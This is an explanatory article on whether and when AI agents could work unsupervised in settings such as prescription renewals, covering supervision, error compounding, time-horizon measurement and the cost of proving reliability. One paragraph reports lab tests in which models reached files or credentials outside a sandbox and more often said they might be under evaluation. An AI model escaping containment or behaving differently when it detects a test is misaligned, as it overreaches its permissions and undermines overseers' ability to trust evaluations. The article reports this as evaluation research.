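# When Highly Autonomous AI Agents Could Work Unsupervised in High-Stakes Settings

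## Highly autonomous agents and what high-stakes use demands

An AI agent is a large language model, a program that produces text, running in a loop with tools and choosing each action until it judges the task done. While a chatbot only answers questions, an agent can search records, edit files, send messages and place orders. Companies already use agents for programming and office work, with people checking much of the output. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about whether, and how soon, agents will be dependable enough to work without that check where a mistake could injure someone, lose a great deal of money or do irreversible damage. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use "autonomous" and "reliable" to mean different things.

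Some writers call these systems generative agents. Researchers at Stanford and Google coined that phrase in 2023 for simulated characters living in a small virtual town. Here, the phrase means a system that does real work for someone.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself cannot open a file or send an email. The software around it, which engineers call the scaffold or harness, supplies the tools, memory and permissions. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, an overview of agents in 2026, describes the cycle that nearly all agents follow. The scaffold builds a prompt from the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a short text specifying a tool and what to do with it. If the model returns a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the expanded prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until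 the model returns a final answer or the scaffold reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

Suppose a patient writes to her clinic that she is running out of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. The scaffold puts her message into a prompt along with the clinic's rules and a list of tools. The model first requests her medication record, which the scaffold fetches and adds to the prompt. It then requests her latest kidney tests, and after receiving them issues a tool call to send a renewal to the pharmacy. If the clinic's settings require approval for the pharmacy tool, the scaffold holds the order until a doctor confirms it; otherwise the order goes out. Only that one permission differs between the two cases, so a clinic could move its agent from supervised to unsupervised work in an afternoon, without any advance in the technology.

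Pharmacies have long had software that refills prescriptions automatically by following steps a programmer wrote in advance. An agent works out the steps itself, so it can handle messages the programmer didn't foresee, such as a patient mentioning a new drug from another clinic, but nobody can list beforehand everything it might do. Developers who need more control combine agents with conventional automation because, according to The Decoder, agents are "often not predictable enough". A clinic might add a fixed rule, outside the model, that blocks every opioid and every change of dose, whatever the model outputs.

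Memory is a weak point because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and every tool result uses up more of it. Scaffolds summarise older material to save space, but a summary can omit an important detail, such as a patient's comment that her lip swelled after an earlier dose. Each new session also starts blank, so the scaffold keeps notes in files for the next session to read. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey the move towards agents with permanent workspaces of this sort in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*. They report that a badly formatted action, a missing result or an uncorrected early error could make an entire task fail in earlier agents, and that errors still accumulate over long tasks in current ones. They add that safety becomes harder once a model's outputs are actions with side effects. For example, a person can catch a wrong dose suggested by a chatbot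 before ordering it, but an agent may have sent the order before anyone notices.

### Degrees of supervision

People can supervise an agent more or less closely, and the difference lies mainly in when they get to see a mistake.

| Supervision | What people do | When a wrong renewal comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | A doctor confirms every renewal before the pharmacy receives it | Before the patient gets the drug, if the doctor spots the error |
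| Monitoring with power to stop | Someone watches the agent at work and can halt it | While the agent is running, after some orders have gone out |
| Review afterwards | A doctor reads the day's renewals, or a sample of them | Hours or days later |
| None | Nobody looks | When a patient or pharmacist complains |

An agent works unsupervised if no person reviews its actions before they take effect. Under this strict definition, an agent is supervised only if a person approves each action. A clinic with a nightly audit and a stop button still runs its agent unsupervised, though it might fairly call this human oversight. People can also approve actions without reviewing them carefully. A doctor who confirms three hundred prescription renewals in an afternoon has probably not read three hundred records.

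A hypothetical example shows the limits of reviewing orders after they go out. If the agent handles 10,000 renewals a day and gets one in a thousand dangerously wrong, ten patients a day receive a dangerous renewal. A reviewer who reads a random 5% of the orders will find one of these about every two days, by which time about twenty have gone out. Such sampling is a decent way to measure the error rate, but it does very little for the patients who have already received dangerous renewals.

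### What makes a setting high-stakes

A setting is high-stakes when a single error can cause serious, costly or irreversible harm. The speed of the harm also matters, because it determines which kind of supervision can still help. An agent can delete a company's database in seconds, before a person watching the screen can stop it. A wrong prescription renewal takes longer to cause harm, which leaves time for the pharmacist or patient to notice the error, or for the clinic to phone the patient the next morning.

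The stakes depend on the particular action and the person it affects. For most people who take lisinopril, an agent that renews the prescription for one unnecessary month does little harm. If a patient has become pregnant since her last visit, the same agent placing the same order with the same tool can cause an irreversible injury to the fetus. "Healthcare" is also too coarse a label because an agent that sends appointment reminders in the same clinic is doing low-stakes work.

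The popular compromise of letting an agent handle easy cases alone and pass hard ones to a doctor works only as well as the agent can recognise when it lacks information. If the agent overlooks a pregnancy, a hard case looks easy and the doctor never sees it. Fixed rules help, such as requiring a recent answer about pregnancy before renewing a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy, but they only cover dangers that somebody thought of.

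### Capability and reliability in December 2026

Which model leads in early December 2026 depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, weights knowledge work, coding, science and general questions equally in its Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the top score, 65, at its maximum effort setting, but takes about 44 minutes and $27 per task, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. At a lower setting, the leading models all tie at 62, according to *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi. People comparing anonymous answers on the website Arena ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first and Fable 5.2 seventh in the week to 22 November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from a Chinese technology site.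 The work that people routinely hand over is more modest than these rankings might suggest. Software is the leading use. Anthropic says that AI writes over 90% of its code, with engineers supervising, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic lansează modelul AI Fable 5.2*. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that business users' weekly requests to its most advanced models rose 3.5-fold per person between April and November, and that technical staff relied on those models more than administrators or salespeople did. However, a request to a model need not involve an agent. Consumers in six countries can also have an agent do routine chores in the background free of charge, according to HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*, a Japanese news digest.

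Rankings like these mostly measure capability, which is what an agent can do at least some of the time. Reliability is whether the agent does it consistently, even when conditions change, and whether its failures are predictable and limited in severity. The Artificial Analysis index rewards something close to reliability by scoring models for not inventing answers, but that score carries only 5% of the weight.

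Capable agents can achieve a lot when a computer can check their results quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's November models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A thousand agents rewrote an existing proof in a form that a computer can verify, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. When a step is wrong, the checking program rejects it and the agents can try again. Nobody has a program like that for the pregnant patient's renewal, and the clinic does not get a second try if the decision is wrong.

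A small test by the technology outlet VentureBeat illustrates the gap. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports that the testers planted five faults in a real software project of about 8,400 lines and gave each of four models three attempts at each fault. Fable 5.2 succeeded in 10 of its 15 attempts. It fixed the easiest fault every time and never fixed the hardest, in which two errors masked each other. The other seven successes were spread over three faults with three attempts each. Seven is not a multiple of three, so Fable must have fixed at least one of those faults on one attempt and failed on another. On a leaderboard, that fault would count as within the model's capability. Fifteen attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, and a cap of 70 tool calls per attempt may explain some of the failures. When VentureBeat raised the cap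 to 100, Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, went from nine successes to ten.

Besides being inconsistent, agents can misread requests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI presents Astra as its model for the hardest projects. Mowshowitz complains that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He is one critic, drawing partly on other users' reactions, and gives no measured rate. Still, the weakness he describes would matter more in a clinic than a few points on an index. An agent there would need to interpret simple requests from patients, such as "the usual, but not the water tablets", correctly every time.

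### Able, shown and allowed

"When will agents renew prescriptions on their own?" combines at least three questions: whether an agent can do the work reliably, whether anyone can show that it does, and whether those in charge allow it. Forecasts often merge these questions, though the answer to each can become yes at a different time.

Whether an agent is capable enough to work unsupervised in medicine depends on the standard it must meet. One possible standard is that it makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, but an average error rate does not show how the mistakes are distributed. Doctors' mistakes are scattered, whereas a single blind spot in an agent used by ten thousand clinics would affect all of them. However, engineers who find the blind spot can correct it everywhere within days, which no medical school can do. People who weigh these two points differently will set different standards,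 and so predict different dates for unsupervised use from the same test results.

Showing that the agent is reliable takes a long time because the errors that matter are rare. Suppose the clinic will tolerate one dangerous renewal in 10,000. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no dangerous error in *n* independent renewals is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls below 5% only when *n* reaches about 3/*p*, so the clinic needs roughly 30,000 renewals in a row without a dangerous error before it can claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below its limit. Those renewals have to resemble the ones the agent will meet later, and if the supplier replaces the model halfway through, much of the evidence may no longer apply. The clinic could sensibly collect the cases while a doctor approves every renewal, provided the doctor reads them closely enough to catch the errors.

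Laboratory tests are also hard to interpret when a model may detect that it is being tested. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Compared with any other recent Claude model, the new models more often produced statements that they might be under evaluation, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% may not carry over to a clinic.

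Lawmakers decide who may prescribe, insurers decide what they will cover, and a hospital can refuse a product that the law permits. Their permission can come well after proof that an agent is reliable, or never. It can also come first, when a regulator licenses a narrow trial to collect that proof, as in the first real prescription pilots. Two forecasters who name 2027 and 2035 for "autonomous prescribing" may therefore agree about the technology and disagree only about when legislatures will allow it. More investment in language models most directly affects what agents can do. It does less to speed up the careful checking of 30,000 prescription renewals, and even less to speed up a medical board's decision.

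Several kinds of evidence help in judging whether agents can do the work. Reliability theory explains how small error rates add up over a long task. Time-horizon tests measure capability by the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, and repeated trials under changed conditions measure consistency. Company records describe agents in daily use, usually with people close by. Incidents in which agents exceeded their authority reveal failures that testing missed, but seldom how common those failures are. Licensed deployments are the best guide to what regulators accept as proof and what they then permit. For estimating when agents could work unsupervised, data on investment and computing power are relevant to how quickly models improve, and research inside an AI laboratory is relevant to how much AI speeds up its own development. Forecasts give specific years, and anyone can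 check their track record.

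## How small error rates add up to failed tasks

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most of its long tasks, because each step is another chance to make one. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each step right independently with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The agent completes the task with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 99% per step, it completes about 90% of ten-step tasks, half of 69-step tasks and 5% of 300-step tasks.

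Under this geometric law, high-stakes tasks require very low error rates per step. If a clinic tolerates one dangerous prescription renewal in 10,000 and a renewal takes ten steps, its agent can make about one dangerous error per 100,000 steps. If a renewal takes a hundred steps, the limit is about one per million. A company that gives a better model longer tasks therefore uses up some of the improvement.

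### A half-life for agents

The geometric law is awkward to apply to office tasks because the number of steps depends on the agent and its scaffold. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) instead measured task length in minutes of human work. He used test results from METR, a nonprofit that gives agents software and research tasks and estimates how long skilled people need for each one. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) stresses that the horizon measures how much human work the agent can replace. The agent itself usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

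Ord proposed that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of human work, however much of the task it has already completed. Statisticians call this risk the hazard rate. Radioactive atoms decay at a constant hazard rate, which is why each isotope has a half-life, and in Ord's model the half-life of an agent is its 50% horizon, *T*<sub>50</sub>. On a task of length *t*,

success rate = 2<sup>−*t*/*T*<sub>50</sub></sup>

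Solving for the length gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

*T*<sub>*p*</sub> = *T*<sub>50</sub> × log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours completes half of its 16-hour tasks and a quarter of its 32-hour tasks, since doubling the length squares the success rate. To succeed 80% of the time, it must keep to tasks of 5.2 hours or less. The limit is 14 minutes for 99% success and 83 seconds for 99.9%. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten, so an agent has to double its 50% horizon more than three times to gain one more nine on tasks of the same length.

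Ord's evidence was modest. He drew exponential curves over METR's published charts for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's curves. Under his formula, the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. He considered that close enough given the noise in the data, and called for a formal comparison.

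### Why the shape of the curve matters so much

METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line along which success falls as the logarithm of task length rises. A second parameter, β, sets the curve's steepness. In a later note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability *p* as *T*<sub>*p*</sub> = *T*<sub>50</sub> × (1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, offers a way to understand such curves by treating a task like a chess opponent whose rating depends on the task's length. The agent's chance of success depends on the gap between its own rating and the task's. In this model a long task is one strong opponent, whereas in Ord's it is a long series of weak ones.

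Gus Hamilton (2026) tried a third curve, the Weibull distribution, which comes from survival analysis (the statistics of how long things last). It resembles Ord's model, except that the hazard can rise or fall during the task.

Suppose the agent with the 16-hour horizon also completes 80% of tasks that take people 3.1 hours. Ord's model has only one parameter, so the 16-hour horizon fixes its 80% horizon at 5.2 hours, and it cannot match the 3.1-hour figure. The logistic and Weibull curves can both fit the two points exactly, but they diverge at higher success rates.

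| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 16 seconds | 4 seconds |

For an agent with a given 50% horizon, the longest estimate of the 99.9% horizon is almost twenty times the shortest. Existing data cannot show which estimate is right. Hamilton compared the logistic and Weibull curves on 14 language models, and each curve fitted seven of them better. The gap can be wider than in the table when each curve is fitted to all the results instead of two points. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) put the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic one. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull on general grounds, but called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

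Failures on trivial tasks can shift the estimates a great deal. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and these failures flatten the fitted logistic curve. METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the results, it lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. It also almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours. One of METR's alternative curves caps success at 99.5% on even the shortest task, by analogy with people, who may fail trivial tasks once in 100 or 200 attempts. If agents do have such a minimum failure rate, no task is short enough for them to succeed 99.9% of the time, so they have no 99.9% horizon.

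METR estimates that measuring the 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. Its whole suite has about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. Nearly all the tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2% were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

### Whether the risk rises or falls during a task

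Hamilton's curves suggested that the hazard falls as a task goes on, for every model he tested. He compared this to infant mortality, where those who survive the early dangers tend to live on. The pattern was stronger for people than for AI. Ord accepted the result and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard. Compared with a constant hazard, a falling hazard with the same 50% horizon means more failures on short tasks and fewer on long ones. An agent that must be right 99% of the time is limited to short tasks, so it faces the higher failure rate.

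However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves mathematically that a curve of success against task length cannot show what happens within a task, because tasks vary in difficulty. If half the tasks are hard, with 90% success per step, and half are easy, with 99.9%, the agent completes 67% of all tasks at ten steps, 48% at fifty and 45% at a hundred. The risk per step never changes within any task, yet the curve falls steeply and then levels off, as it might if the agent became more careful along the way. It levels off because by fifty steps the agent fails almost every hard task, so nearly all its remaining successes are on easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

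Repeated runs offer a way around the problem. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard rises, the second hour of the longer task is riskier than the first, so two successes at the one-hour task are more likely than one success at the two-hour task. Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no clear signs of a falling hazard for any model. In the older of two data releases, pairs of runs from different batches suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the newer release, they suggested one for three of the five leading models with suitable data. But when Zhao used only tasks whose length came from timing real people, the sign of a rising hazard disappeared for all ten leading models in the newer release.

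The result also depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with these data, including that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer task. The numbers would look the same if tasks got harder for AI faster than they got longer for people. Zhao's paper is a recent preprint by one author, who discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics. Its negative result, that a flattening curve does not imply a falling hazard, is firmer because the example of treacherous and easy tasks is enough to show it.

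Breaking a long job into short runs with fresh starts should help if an agent's risk of error rises during a run. If the risk is constant, the breaks help only by giving someone a chance to check the work.

### Looking inside the runs

Recording errors step by step is a more direct way to study the hazard. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) did this for nine models in 10,664 runs of artificial tasks with 2 to 32 dependent steps. In three of the four kinds of task, the model tracked account balances, followed a variable through a series of changes, or applied edits to a short text. In the fourth, it used a tool to follow a hidden chain one link at a time and could not plan the route in advance. A program checked every answer.

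A geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, and reliability averaged 61% per step. Accuracy also fell within long runs, from 58% of steps in the first third to 44% in the last. Mittal interprets this as an accelerating hazard, but the figures do not establish that. A hazard rate covers only runs that are still on course, whereas the accuracy figures include long runs that had already gone wrong. Mittal also found that agents rarely recovered from a first error, so early mistakes that spoiled later steps would produce the same decline even if the risk of a first mistake stayed constant.

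The results of the chain-following task, the one most like an agent's work, fit the geometric law poorly. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, completed every chain of two or four links and 87% of chains with eight, but only 13% of chains with sixteen, far below the 76% that the law predicts (the square of 87%). A few models even did better on longer chains than on shorter ones. All the success rates in this part of the study are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about fifteen runs per length.

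Mittal's projections to other benchmarks are even less reliable. Mittal projects 42% success on eight-step tasks from the average reliability of 61%, but 0.61<sup>8</sup> is about 2%. The single-author preprint covers models including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku but no leading system of 2026. It is decent evidence that errors compound in older models on artificial tasks, but the 61% figure is almost no help in estimating how often a current agent would mishandle a step in a clinic.

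The study's more useful finding is that success declined faster with task length when Mittal shortened the history a model could see but kept the number of steps the same. The trimming and summarising that scaffolds do to save space may therefore make agents somewhat less reliable.

### Repairs and weak steps

An agent can still complete a task after a wrong step if it notices and corrects the mistake. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage. It then has a 50% chance of completing a task of 693 steps, compared with 69 steps if it corrected nothing. Halving the original error rate without any corrections would raise that length only to 138 steps.

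People may keep succeeding at long tasks partly because they fix their mistakes. Ord noted that people in METR's data completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. If their success rate had halved with every additional 1.5 hours, they would have completed only about 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. But the people also differed in skill, which would by itself make their success rate fall more slowly as tasks got longer, just as the mixture of easy and treacherous tasks does for agents.

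An agent can repair an error only if something reveals it in time, as the checking program did for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The clinic's agent might catch a swapped dose by rereading the order before sending it, but once the patient has taken the drug, it is too late. Checks are therefore most useful just before an irreversible action.

Some steps are also more likely to fail than others. If nine steps of a renewal succeed 99.99% of the time and the tenth succeeds 99% of the time, the whole renewal succeeds 98.9% of the time. Making the nine good steps perfect would raise that only to 99%. A clinic that knows its weak step could have a doctor check that step and leave the rest to the agent. This is harder to do if the weak step varies from patient to patient.

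Like steps, minutes of human work don't all carry the same risk of failure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. If the hazard per minute were constant, a 30-minute task would carry fifteen times the risk of a 2-minute one. The estimates of the 99% horizon in the table all lie between 2 and 14 minutes, a range in which a task's length does little to predict its difficulty.

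The kind of work also affects how quickly errors add up. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a human from under 5 minutes to over two hours. It scored each attempt by the weighted share of the task's parts that the agent completed. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A clinic's paperwork may resemble the document tasks more than the software ones, in which case METR's curves would be a poor guide to how fast errors accumulate there.

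Even the 80% horizon is disputed for this reason. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) used a statistical model that allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it estimated an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random. METR's estimate was 15 minutes. A statistician who does some work with METR replied that his own model, which also averaged over easy and hard tasks, put the 80% horizons of recent leading models at about twice METR's values. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty. Since careful analysts disagree this much about the 80% horizon, a 99.9% horizon calculated from the same data deserves very little trust.

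### Why several copies may be no safer than one

A clinic could run three copies of its agent on every renewal and go with the majority. If each copy errs 1% of the time and the errors are independent, at least two copies err in only about 0.03% of cases. But suppose 0.8 percentage points of that 1% come from a blind spot all the copies share, such as overlooking a pregnancy recorded in a scanned letter. Voting then removes almost all the random errors but none of the shared ones, so the error rate falls only from 1% to about 0.8%.

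METR's repeated runs suggest that copies of the same system share many of their errors. Nguyen and Fithian report that when a system attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if success had depended only on the system, the length of the task and luck. Some tasks are evidently much harder for a given system than their length suggests, and the system tends to fail those every time. Nguyen and Fithian did not test voting, and copies with different instructions or agents from different developers might share fewer errors. Consistent errors also have an advantage, because a type of case that an agent always gets wrong is easier to find and block than a random error.

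### The cost of proof

If the failure rate can't be estimated from a curve, someone has to count failures. The rule of three gives the number of runs this takes. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit, an agent must complete about three divided by that limit in independent runs without a failure, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The clinic's limit of one in 10,000 therefore requires 30,000 renewals without a failure. A limit of 1% requires 300 runs, which matches METR's estimate of the number of tasks it would need in each range of task lengths.

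The test is hard to pass, even for an agent that meets the clinic's limit. A single dangerous error raises the number of renewals required to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. An agent with a true error rate of one in 20,000, half the clinic's limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 renewals without a dangerous error. At a true rate of one in 100,000, the chance is 74%. An agent therefore needs an error rate about ten times lower than the limit to be likely to pass at the first attempt.

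An agent may pass a trial that barely tests it on rarer dangers. If one patient in a thousand is pregnant, 30,000 renewals will include only about thirty for pregnant patients. If the agent makes no errors on those thirty, the rule of three shows only that its error rate for pregnant patients is probably below 10%.

Other industries faced this problem long before language models. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation analyzed it for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes in the United States were then killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A company such as Waymo can cover it faster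 by running more cars, and it can also learn from minor crashes, which are far more common than deaths.

Commercial aviation regulators set an even stricter target: any failure that could destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a direct test would need three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail, install backups and argue that a part and its backup will not fail for the same reason. That argument does not hold for three copies of one language model, because they share weaknesses.

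A new version of the model can make much of this work obsolete, because the 30,000 renewals test only one combination of model, instructions and tools. Retraining changes a model's behavior in ways that nobody can fully trace, so the new version may introduce new errors even if it does better on average. A clinic that handles a hundred renewals a day needs 300 days to collect its evidence, so it would never finish a trial if the supplier replaced the model every three months.

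The clinic could insist on keeping one version and go without the improvements in later ones. It could also save its old cases, with the doctors' decisions, and test each new version on them in an afternoon. That would catch many new errors, provided the developer has not trained the model on those cases. It would work less well for conversations in which the agent asks a question, because the saved cases contain only patients' answers to the old version's questions.

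## Tests of how long a task agents can complete

Counting failures can show whether a particular agent is safe enough for a particular job, but not how quickly agents in general are improving. The best-known attempt to measure that improvement is the time-horizon chart that the nonprofit METR launched in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explained that models were becoming more capable but still could not reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant. METR suspected that agents had the skills for single steps but struggled to string many of them together, so it measured how long a task they could complete.

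### How METR measures a time horizon

The nonprofit METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task. They get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results. About four people typically attempt each task, Nguyen and Fithian report. METR ignores the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

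These times come from people METR hires who have never seen the project before, and an employee who knows the code would often be faster. A nurse who has known a patient for years might likewise need five minutes to answer a question that takes an agency nurse half an hour. METR therefore thinks its times overstate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job. Leaving out the failed attempts probably makes the times for hard tasks too short, since the people who gave up might have needed the longest.

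METR then tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, picks one that suits the model, and starts six separate runs on each task in the full suite. A program scores every run. Because an agent can sometimes score well without doing the task, METR also searches the runs for signs of cheating, and several reviewers decide whether to change a run's score.

Finally, METR fits the logistic curve described earlier, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives even odds of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it gives odds of four to one. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes but the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points imply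 that each doubling of task length cut the agent's odds of success by a third, so it would still succeed about 31% of the time on a 19-hour task, four times its 50% horizon. With a curve this shallow, an agent fails some short tasks even though it completes some very long ones.

An agent that succeeds half the time at every two-hour task has the same horizon as one that always completes half of those tasks and always fails the rest. GPT-5 fell between these extremes in METR's tests. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

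### From three minutes to sixteen hours

The 50% horizon doubled at least eight times in just over three years, from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The first five rows below come from Time Horizon 1.1, a larger task suite that METR released in January 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. The dates are release dates, except for Claude Mythos Preview, whose date is when METR added it to its chart, in May 2026.

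| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
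| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January figures predate the correction, so those for the more recent models are probably somewhat too high. The change is small compared with the confidence intervals.

The horizon's calculated doubling time depends on which models and tasks are included. METR's original suite had 170 tasks. For the January release, METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, many of them because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was faulty.

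| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days, using old results for the earliest models |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

These differences grow quickly in a forecast. Over one year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 if it doubles every 196 days, about 7 if it doubles every 131 days, and 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

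Changing the task suite altered the trend for the same models. Between an early version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones, because GPT-4's estimate fell by 35% and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks are probably a slightly different mix of difficulties, and acknowledges that it has no strict rule for choosing them. Zhao counted 155 tasks and 1,707 runs that appear in both suites, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

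METR tested whether the growth is exponential. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date. METR has not fitted an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because it has seen no slowing. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, and small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. This is a sensible reason not to publish a ceiling, but it also means the chart can't be used to predict a slowdown before it starts.

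### The November 2026 update

By mid-2026 the best models were too capable for the suite to measure well, and on 20 November METR extended the scale. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on work related to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an MIT Technology Review article, METR's update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite.

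The best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal takes both figures from The Information, a technology news outlet, and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models. A rounded figure relayed through two publications is less reliable than an estimate with a confidence interval, but the working-week figure fits the earlier results. Lee gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours in August 2025. To reach 40 hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the horizon had to double 3.7 times in 13 months, or once every three and a half months.

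The update supports continued rapid growth, but it gives no good reason to think that growth sped up or slowed down during 2026. The new doubling time of 3.6 months is slightly shorter than the roughly four months that Newsroom America and Faisal both attribute to the earlier chart, though the original chart of March 2025 showed seven. It is longer than the fastest estimate from January 2026, which was 89 days. The new tasks could account for that whole difference, since the last change of task suite moved the estimate by about as much.

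METR also gave the models work that calls for judgment, and they did much worse. In one test the models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another test the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

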